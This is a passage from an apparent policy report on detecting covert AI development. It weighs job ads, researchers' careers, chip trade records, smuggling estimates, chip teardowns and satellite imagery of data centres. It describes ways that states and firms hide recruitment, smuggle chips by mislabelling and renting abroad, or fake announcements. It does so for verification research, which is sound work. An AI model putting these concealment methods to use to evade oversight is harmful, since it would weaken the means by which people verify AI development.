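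Ng's own estimate, based on 269,347 English-language interview reviews by applicants, is that up to 21% of advertisements may be ghost jobs. Ng had ChatGPT classify some of the reviews as suggesting a ghost job or not, then trained a smaller language model on the results to classify the rest. Ng did not check the classifications with employers. The estimate could be too high because a badly run interview can look like a sham, or too low because advertisements that never lead to an interview produce no reviews. Ng's definition also includes advertisements that employers use to collect candidates for future vacancies. Ghost jobs were more common in specialised industries and larger firms, so job advertisements may be a less reliable indicator for AI companies.

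Real vacancies can also go unfilled. An article from SHRM, an American association of human-resources professionals, mentions jobs earmarked for an internal candidate and old listings that nobody took down.

If 21% of OpenAI's chip listings were ghost jobs, four or five of them would not be real vacancies, but the others would still point to a chip programme. Ordinary ghost jobs therefore distort estimates of headcount more than inferences about strategy. Deliberate deception is a bigger problem, because a company trying to mislead analysts would invent exactly the listings they look for. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI developers do this. One check is to wait, because a company that has advertised for chip engineers for a year should employ some people who say publicly that they design its chips.

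### Recruiting out of sight

A large organisation can staff a new project without advertising by moving people it already employs, but only if they have the skills it needs. This can hide activity unintentionally. DeepMind's job listings, for example, reveal little about how it sells its models, because Google's existing sales staff do that work. An employer can also recruit through contractors or agencies, which keeps its name off the job advert but lets more outsiders learn something about the project.

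Governments can go further and remove the public record. China set up the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 to attract leading scientists, mainly Chinese citizens who had studied or worked abroad. Universities and companies at first eagerly promoted the people they recruited through it. In late September 2018, as the FBI investigated participants, Chinese authorities ordered official media to stop covering the plan, according to CCAS's *China Puts 'Thousand Talents Plan' on Hold*, a summary of Taiwanese reporting. One recipient told the South China Morning Post that he had been asked to delete every reference to the plan from his homepage (*As China and US spar over tech, scientists would rather not talk*). Recipients' names vanished from the official website. The newspaper's *China mutes volume on Thousand Talents Plan as US spy concerns rise* adds that many news articles about the plan also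 disappeared from the Chinese internet.

The clean-up was visible. Anyone who had saved the old pages could see what was missing, and a document circulated online, bearing the seal of China's main science-funding agency, that told staff to keep the plan's name out of written notices. Georgetown's CSET says the government then rebranded the plan while its recruitment efforts kept expanding. CSET still catalogued Chinese talent programmes from the public websites of ministries, state media and universities. The government thus hid individual participants more successfully than it hid the policy, and recruitment apparently suffered little.

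### Keeping experts at home

China has also restricted its AI specialists' travel in stages. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were advising AI leaders to avoid the United States, for fear that they would reveal information or be detained by American authorities. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* notes that there was no formal ban. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly limited its employees' travel at about the same time, but The Decoder could not establish whether the company or the state was responsible.

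By May 2026, Bloomberg was reporting that founders, researchers and executives doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, points out that Beijing had held the passports of academics and state-company executives for years, so only the focus on AI and private firms was new. In September, Bloomberg reported that the rule now covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, stresses that this is not a blanket ban and that outsiders don't know whether it applies to every restricted specialist's family. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) adds that Beijing plans to restrict more people. The last two articles relay the same Bloomberg story and its anonymous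 sources, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Some of the legal basis for restricting staff movements is public. Rules in force since September 15, 2026 let Chinese authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology-trade regulations in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes separate investment rules, in force since July, that restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders.

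These measures show that Beijing considers the researchers valuable and fears losing them or their knowledge, but not what any of them is working on. A broad travel rule even gives a secret project some cover, because it keeps researchers on ordinary projects at home too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of researchers on covert projects stop attending foreign conferences, as do 10% of comparable researchers on ordinary projects. An analyst who initially sees a 10% chance that a researcher is on a covert project should raise it to 40% if that researcher stops attending. If a travel rule then keeps away 90% of the covert group and 60% of the ordinary group, the same absence should raise the estimate to only 14%.

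Researchers can also be absent abroad for reasons unrelated to AI. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that Chinese authorities often deny passports to people from areas they associate with online fraud or illegal emigration, and have long restricted passports in areas where mostly Tibetans and Uyghurs live. Elsewhere, well-known researchers drop out of view because they fall ill, care for children, move into management or join an unannounced start-up. There seem to be no good figures for how often researchers disappear for such unrelated reasons, so an analyst has to guess the rate.

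### How few people a secret project needs

Estimates of the relevant workforce depend on who is counted. Scher's range runs from thousands, for technical staff at the leading AI companies, to tens of millions, for all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. A single project can be far smaller. DeepSeek had about 130 employees in March 2025, when Chinese local governments were already adopting its models, although its parent, a hedge fund, employed about 200 more. A covert project could also do without salespeople, for whom OpenAI and Anthropic post many job ads.

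Such a team might leave little trace. If there are 20,000 relevant specialists and 2% drop out of public view each year for ordinary reasons, that makes 400 disappearances a year. A project that recruits 130 people in one year raises the total by about a third, which a careful analyst might notice. Spread over three years, the same recruitment adds about 43 a year and could pass for normal variation. It would be obvious only if the recruits had something in common, such as a speciality. In a speciality of 300 people, where six would normally disappear in a year, the loss of 40 would be hard to miss.

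Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence-gathering are probably the best ways to find covert researchers under an agreement that banned some AI research. Investigators could also check financial records for suspicious hiring, interview experts, search for the notes researchers tend to keep, or run sting operations with fake job offers. Almost all of these methods require government powers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also expected interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, but Scher co-wrote that paper, so it isn't fully independent support. Public papers and profiles would mostly help investigators decide whom to interview.

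Scher guesses that a ban would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, which would leave fewer legitimate projects for a covert one to hide among. But honest researchers would abandon the banned subjects too, so a halt in publishing would no longer distinguish them from researchers who had moved to secret work.

### The advertisement and the career

A known expert's career is much harder to hide or fake than a job advertisement, judging by the five tests and the resources needed to fake each one.

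| Question | Job advertisement | Career of a known expert |
|---|---|---|
| Is it necessary to the work? | No | Partly: projects still need experts, but not famous ones |
| Who keeps the record? | Mostly the employer | Past employers, publishers and conference organisers |
| How many independent copies are there? | Few, unless someone archives the page | Many of the past career, few of the present job |
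| Is there a substitute that leaves no trace? | A private approach or an internal transfer | An able unknown |
| Does hiding it slow the project? | A little, through fewer applicants | Often, by cutting the expert off from colleagues |
| What does a fake cost? | Almost nothing | A large salary and the expert's cooperation |

The easiest way to keep hiring out of the career record is to recruit people whom nobody is watching. Bloomberg reported in September, according to InternetUA, that much of China's AI elite emerged only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a list of important names from before then would have missed them. Bloomberg also suggests a drawback to travel limits, which could push ambitious specialists to emigrate early in their careers, before the state has any reason to stop them.

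AI that does research makes even researchers' careers a weaker indicator. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. Such systems are easy to copy and have no former colleagues who would notice their absence. A laboratory that stops advertising for researchers may then simply have automated their jobs. Most AI research still needs both experts and computing power, but Scher argues that once AI systems are good enough at it, a secret project will need only the computing power, and therefore the chips.

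## Do trade records show where AI chips go?

Very few companies can make a leading AI chip, so chips are easier to follow than researchers. Each chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how concentrated the industry is. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic and dominates the packaging that joins logic to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.

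Anyone who buys AI chips depends on companies that keep their own records. TSMC invoices Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, and Nvidia sells to server makers such as Super Micro and Gigabyte. A distributor or cloud company buys the servers, a carrier moves them, and the exporting and importing governments may log the shipment. The final buyer can lie on its own forms but can't alter TSMC's accounts. Analysts can also estimate a ceiling on production, since no designer can ship more chips than its memory supply allows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database of how much advanced logic, memory and packaging the leading designers use.

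Most of the invoices are confidential, though export-control investigators can demand them. Outsiders have to work from customs totals, shipping documents and company accounts.

### What each record contains

A customs declaration carries a product code from an international list of goods. Governments add up the declarations and publish how much their country traded with each other country under each code. According to the trade-data site World Trade Atlas, the codes that cover AI hardware also cover ordinary processors, memory and PCs, so the totals don't show how many AI chips were traded.

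Trade totals are more useful where there is little legitimate trade. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites a Nikkei Asia analysis of customs data, which found that shipments of American chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022, when sanctions had closed the normal routes. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia also rose, from $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion in March 2025. But Malaysia has its own data-centre industry, and Tom's Hardware could not tell whether the machines were for that industry or for smuggling into China.

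A bill of lading, the receipt a carrier issues for cargo, names the sender and the recipient, which customs totals do not. Data firms sell copies from some countries. Investigators can start with a company known to have broken export rules, find its foreign suppliers, and look for those suppliers' other customers. Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland (2021), in *Signals in the Noise*, tested this approach on nuclear-related trade. Searching by product code was little help in finding new suspects. Machine-learning models applied to more than four million records produced 50 new leads. During the two-year project, the US government put at least ten of the organisations the researchers had identified on an export-control list.

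C4ADS (2026), the non-profit research group that ran the project with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, has since used similar data to look for Nvidia chips and found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million as part of larger contracts. At that price, about $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would contain fewer than 500 chips. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the documents, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

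Company accounts are better for large, legal purchases. Nvidia reports what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its biggest customers, and listed cloud companies report their capital spending. Analysts can check some company figures against each other. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, reported 53,000 chips and 70 MW of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 MW a year later. The additions work out at 1,472 watts per chip, close to the 1,454 watts Epoch AI calculated from the servers' specifications. If CoreWeave had invented 50,000 of those chips, it would also have had to invent about 74 MW of capacity to keep the figures consistent.

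### Comparing both ends of a shipment

Mirror statistics are two countries' separate records of the same trade. The classic study is Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei's *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), which measured the gap between Hong Kong's recorded exports to China and China's recorded imports from Hong Kong for each product. Chinese importers who owed tax had a reason to understate what arrived, while Hong Kong exporters had much less reason to lie. Each extra percentage point of Chinese tax was associated with a gap about 3% larger. The gap also tended to be larger when similar products were taxed less, which suggests that importers were declaring some goods as the lower-taxed products.

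Two countries' records of the same trade never match exactly. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not, and the two countries may list different trading partners for a cargo that stops in a third port. But there is no obvious reason for these discrepancies to grow with the tax rate. Fisman and Wei's argument relies on the gap growing with the tax rate, much as Martinez's relies on GDP figures diverging from the satellite data when governments have more to gain.

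Exporters are the ones with a reason to lie about AI chip shipments. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, whereas Malaysia introduced permits for shipping American AI chips in 2025, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The trade records differ as this would predict. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips at roughly $31,000 each, the price implied by the largest American smuggling case. The difference is also about 240 times the value of the shipments that C4ADS could identify individually.

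The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because servers without restricted chips can fall under the same code, and goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in Malaysia's export figures. A test closer to Fisman and Wei's would check whether the gap is larger for controlled servers than for ordinary computers, and whether it changed when Malaysia introduced permits. The comparison also depends on China continuing to publish detailed import figures, which it could stop doing if it wanted to hide the trade.

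### The chip balance

An analyst can also estimate how many AI chips exist and subtract those whose owners are known. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's data. They count 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips worldwide as traced to an owning company, which leaves 4.5 million untraced.

These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's. A Blackwell, from the Nvidia generation after the H100, counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the untraced 4.5 million could be fewer than 2 million physical chips.

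Combining Epoch AI's separate estimates for the end of 2025, including its figure of 71% for the five largest owners, gives the same balance.

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| *Traced to a named company* | *15.7* |
| Chinese customers, not divided by company | 1.12 |
| Everyone else | 3.36 |
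| *Total* | *20.2* |

"Traced" overstates the precision of Epoch AI's method, which didn't follow chips by serial number. For Nvidia chips, Epoch mostly estimated total sales from revenue and divided them among customers using analysts' estimates, Nvidia's statements and capital spending. An error of one percentage point in the combined share of the five largest owners would move about 200,000 H100-equivalents into or out of the untraced group, enough for twenty of the 10,000-chip clusters used as an example earlier.

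Chips whose owners haven't been traced aren't necessarily hidden. The group labelled "everyone else" includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects in countries such as Canada and France, and Tesla, which has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. Many of these owners advertise their chips because they want to rent them out. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster, which would be that large only if one owner had every missing chip. A hidden cluster could still exceed the limit, because a known owner can conceal what its chips are doing. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, not who uses them or where, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use.

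The balance also goes out of date quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the world's stock has probably more than doubled since the end of 2025. If the untraced share has stayed the same, more than 9 million H100-equivalents are now untraced.

A newer database starts from customs records and domestic production. It shows that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The ownership data put Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, but they exclude smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate raises China's share to about 9%, so the two methods roughly agree, although they cover slightly different periods.

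### How many chips are smuggled into China?

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told a House of Representatives committee in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but that industry sources described large operations by early 2024.

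Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They used a simulation that draws uncertain quantities at random many times and records the spread of results. One main calculation multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reuses their ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which gives 118,000 chips. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from sales per seller, where the top of the range is 59 times the bottom.

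As a rough check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Based on the stock that sellers claimed, the total would be around 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers may list the same chips, and sellers can list chips they hope to obtain later.

Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many chips were smuggled into China through 2025. It first added up allegations in indictments and news reports, which covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second estimate, from a model of sellers in China similar to the CNAS one, was 700,000. Combining the two gave a median of 660,000, with a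 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The export-side estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10% to 80%, which changes the estimate eightfold from one end to the other. The final range is probably also too narrow, because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two sides. Averaging reduces the spread, but several of the same cases appear on both sides, so the estimates are not fully independent. They also borrow some assumptions from the CNAS figure, so they don't independently confirm it.

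Two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about 89% of the alleged total. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, summarises reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's first audit found about 86,000. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them, but it did not say how many were there. Nvidia also said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If all of its chips are where they should be, the alleged total falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. But The Information's sources say that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through other companies. It isn't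 clear how far those chips overlap with Megaspeed's own.

### What enforcement has uncovered

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men tied to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling servers to China, as Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports. Prosecutors allege that about $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, and that at least $510 million of them reached China in April and May 2025. Grunewald, drawing on news reports, identifies the front company as OBON, a Bangkok firm. The servers would have needed more than 100 MW of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred MW in total. An analyst with the import records and a list of Thai data centres could have seen this mismatch without access to the company's accounts.

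Malaysian customs officers have caught shipments in transit. In June 2026 they searched a shipment at the free-trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport that was declared as computer parts and found 72 servers containing AI chips worth about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). In October they announced another seizure, worth $12.2 million, which the shipper had declared as electric components. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* refers to charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers, far more than in the June seizure.

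Evidence of where chips go sometimes surfaces in China. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Gigabyte had shipped the server to Malaysia. According to Chinese financing filings, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models.

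Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long maintained that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted in a statement that the Senate Banking Committee published in June 2026. His denial was weak evidence, because a company that wants to keep selling abroad would probably say this whether or not it was true. Grunewald reports that Huang has since said Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. This claim is specific enough to check, but outsiders can't confirm it without Nvidia's figures for the extra warehouses.

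### Chips that trade records miss

The simplest way to hide a shipment of AI chips is to mislabel it. Grunewald and Fist report that smugglers work through foreign shell companies and have described AI chips as tea or toys. A search by product code will miss a mislabelled shipment, but the sender, the route and the original sale remain on record. Trade records are even less useful when every document is accurate but lacks the information the analyst needs.

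Chips rented abroad are the best example of computing power that trade records miss. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). The chips never entered China. American rules generally allow such rentals as long as the chips' owner and its parent company are not based in China. Megaspeed rented servers to Alibaba this way. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. An analyst who counted only legal imports and domestic chips would miss both kinds.

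Chips bought in earlier years are another gap. Epoch AI thinks Chinese customers probably bought between 10% and 20% of Nvidia's A100s, the generation before the H100, before the first export controls. Before April 2025 they also bought almost $18 billion of H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Company accounts record these sales, but there is no public list outside China of where the chips are now. Chips can also be stored just outside a border. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, while Beijing had approved only limited imports to the mainland. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this stock nearly equals, in computing power, Epoch AI's median estimate of all chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

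Chips made domestically don't appear in import records. Of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents attributed to Chinese customers, about 400,000 are legally bought Nvidia chips, and most of the rest are presumably Huawei's Ascend processors. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed and excluding smuggled chips. But domestic production can replace imports only slowly and to a limited extent. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Chip factories also need imported machines, so trade records can still show that a factory is expanding even if they don't cover the chips it makes.

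### Taking the chips apart

Physical inspection can answer some questions that trade records leave open. Engineers open a processor's casing, photograph the die and measure its smallest structures under an electron microscope. Manufacturers lay out and build these structures differently, so comparing them with those in known chips can identify the factory and the process. A forger can easily print a false name on the casing, but copying another manufacturer's process would require a chip factory.

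The Canadian teardown company TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023 and found that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the phone's processor with a 7-nanometre process, more advanced than American export controls were supposed to allow. Customs data could hardly have shown this, because the finished processors had not crossed a border. The phone also contained memory from SK Hynix, which said it no longer did business with Huawei.

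Teardowns have also corrected overestimates. When Huawei released a laptop with a 5-nanometre processor, some observers suspected another Chinese advance. TechInsights reported in January 2024 that TSMC had made the chip around 2020, when Huawei was stockpiling before American restrictions cut it off from TSMC.

In October 2024, TechInsights found a TSMC die inside an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC had already stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after discovering that a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. The sales had left ordinary commercial records, but under another customer's name. In a 2025 report for CSIS, Allen cited government officials who said TSMC had made more than two million such dies. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, combines two of them, so that would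 be enough for about a million processors if none were defective. In 2025 TechInsights also found TSMC dies in 910C samples, along with older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

A teardown shows that at least one chip of a certain origin exists. It can't show how many there are, and in this case that number came from officials. Investigators also have to get hold of a chip first. Grunewald and Fist note that open-source researchers traced chips in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers had collected the hardware. Nobody is collecting servers from Chinese data centres in the same way, and AI processors are harder to buy in a shop than phones.

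### Faking a purchase

Faking an import that would survive these checks is expensive. Epoch AI values the roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents in one alleged diversion case at $250 million, before any smuggler's markup. A bluffer who bought that many chips would own a real 10,000-chip cluster, and could lie only about how it was used or how skilled its owner was. Reselling the chips later would reduce the overall cost, but the resale would also leave records. Fake invoices for chips that don't exist would require a cooperative seller abroad, and an analyst could expose them by checking the exporting country's customs data or the manufacturer's sales. A trader could inflate gross imports by sending the same servers in and out several times, but this would also raise exports.

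A company can announce a chip purchase without completing it. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's H100-generation chips that year, but it never confirmed whether it had. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for a data centre in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI points out that 400,000 chips with their servers and networking should cost about $20 billion, half the reported sum. The larger sum may have included a later expansion or other equipment, so the mismatch isn't evidence of deceit. But the 400,000-chip phase was still incomplete in April 2026, nearly a year after the report, so anyone who counted the chips when they were announced would have included computing power that did not yet exist.

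## Can a large data centre be built unseen?

A large data centre usually takes more than a year to build, mostly in the open, and needs equipment that few other buildings have. At Abilene, Oracle could not use the chips it wanted until builders had finished the halls to hold them, and outsiders could watch that work from above. Whether outsiders notice a large data centre depends mainly on its size and on whether they already know where to look.

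### The order of work

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the usual sequence. Builders clear the site, mark out the data hall, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and add the roof and walls. They then install the cooling equipment and the substation, which converts grid power to a voltage the site can use. Finally, the operator tests everything and starts it up. The process normally takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation. For the biggest American sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reaching 1 gigawatt (GW).

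Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show where the rows of servers will stand. Afterwards, analysts have to judge the building by what surrounds it. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A huge building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the construction of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Land clearing began on October 8, 2023. By February 2025 the first AI building was structurally complete, while two others were still shells. In an image from June 11, 2025, some of the cooling fans had coloured smears around them, a sign that they were turning. It had taken 20 months to get from land clearing to a working building. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s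 compute gap*, add that the builders demolished villages to make room.

### Permits, contractors and neighbours

Construction also creates paperwork. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel. According to Epoch AI, the application gives at least the number and size of the generators, and often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Contractors also disclose details. Crusoe, which is developing the Abilene site, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips in an annual impact report.

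Neighbours may watch a data centre more closely than any analyst does. At Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, the local utility published a satellite picture with the substations labelled. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that in April 2025 a specially commissioned flight photographed 35 gas turbines on the site, although xAI's permits covered only 15. After public complaints xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Such opposition is common in the United States. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of American adults opposed having an AI data centre built in their area.

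The usefulness of these records depends on local law and politics. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that even American states and towns differ in how much construction information they publish. A government building a secret site could exempt it from permits and silence the neighbours with little effect on the project, but it would still have to clear the land and cool the chips.

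### An announcement checked against photographs

In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna Data Centers said it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's statements with satellite images. This first statement was accurate. An image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and freshly disturbed soil.

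On April 21, 2025, Khazna said in a press release that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, with bare ground where the eastern part of the hall would stand. Later images are stronger evidence, because builders can do a lot in 18 days. They show that crews were still covering the dark base layer with what looks like concrete in late May and June, and that the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the study notes. The previous October, the company had promised a working data centre by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it gave December 2026 for the first phase alone. This looks more like careless marketing than a plan to deceive, since a company trying to hide a delay would be unlikely to announce one.

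Putting up a convincing building costs far more than issuing a press release. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of IT power, the power available to the computing equipment, requires about $12 billion of construction, land and utility works and $26 billion of servers and networks. At that rate, building a complete 100 MW site without the computers would cost about $1.2 billion, roughly a third of the price of a real one.

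A cheaper fake would leave out the cooling equipment as well, but analysts would probably notice. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye found nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. One zone had far fewer cooling towers than the others, so they concluded its buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out of their estimate. Dummy cooling units might fool an analyst for longer, but they would show no moving fans or water vapour unless the bluffer ran them.

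### Projects that run late or never arrive

Real projects slip so often that a missed date is poor evidence of a bluff. In November 2025 Epoch AI used satellite images and permits to forecast that five American sites would probably reach 1 GW of total power by July 2026. A year after the forecast, Amazon's site in Indiana and xAI's Colossus 2 had passed 1 GW, and Abilene had reached it or come very close. The other two appear to have fallen short. Epoch AI put Microsoft's site near Atlanta, which it had called borderline in its forecast, at 636 MW of IT power. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%, so the site's total was at most about 950 MW. Meta's Prometheus, in Ohio, was not among the five largest sites, the smallest of which had 473 MW of IT power, so its total was below about 710 MW unless Epoch AI now counts its separate locations one by one.

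The causes of delay are mostly ordinary. Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, describes a construction boom held back by local opposition and by shortages of power and skilled workers. AIAIAI.FYI lists eight American projects that opponents or courts had contested, blocked or stopped by November 2026. It compiled the list by hand, and the true number is presumably far higher.

Plans for later phases deserve the most suspicion, because there is nothing yet to photograph. One report suggests that Horinger could grow to 50 buildings, but Epoch AI treats this as unconfirmed. The Chinese company VNET describes its Bayin Ulanqab campus as part of a 10 GW programme, but Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the campus has 221 MW of IT power in operation. Epoch AI includes a planned data centre in its database only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. An analyst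 who follows that rule will miss some real plans, but won't count a false one unless construction has started.

### Following a site and finding one

Checking a known site is cheap, since a single recent, sharp commercial image costs from a few hundred to several thousand dollars. Searching for an unknown site costs far more. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars a square kilometre, so even at the lowest price, one complete set of images of China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $144 million. The set would be out of date within months.

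Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same places every few days, and the images are free. Each pixel covers a ten-metre square of ground, which is enough to show a large clearing or a new roof but far too coarse to count cooling fans. Analysts can search the free images for clearings, then buy sharper images of the few places that look promising.

Analysts usually start with a tip. Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched Madison County for cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres in the same business park. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably identify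 even very large data centres from images alone, because many of the buildings look too ordinary.

Epoch AI's coverage has grown quickly. In November 2025 it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reports 27% for July 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44%, across 86 sites, for September. The estimate for December 3, 2026 is 46%, with a 90% chance that the true share is between 30% and 79%. Most of the uncovered computing power is probably not secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and has left many below 100 MW unstudied. The coverage figure also does not measure how well Epoch AI would find a hidden site, because almost all the sites it covers belong to owners who made little effort to hide them.

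### A weaker view of China

Only three of the top 60 sites in Liang's report were Chinese. Cottier and Bye have since searched China's main data-centre regions and found just two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. One of them, Bayin Ulanqab, has about 123,000. Horinger and Bayin Ulanqab would hold less than a fifth of the computing power that Epoch AI attributed to Chinese customers at the end of 2025, even before counting smuggled chips. The rest could be in smaller data centres, abroad, in storage or in large sites that nobody has found.

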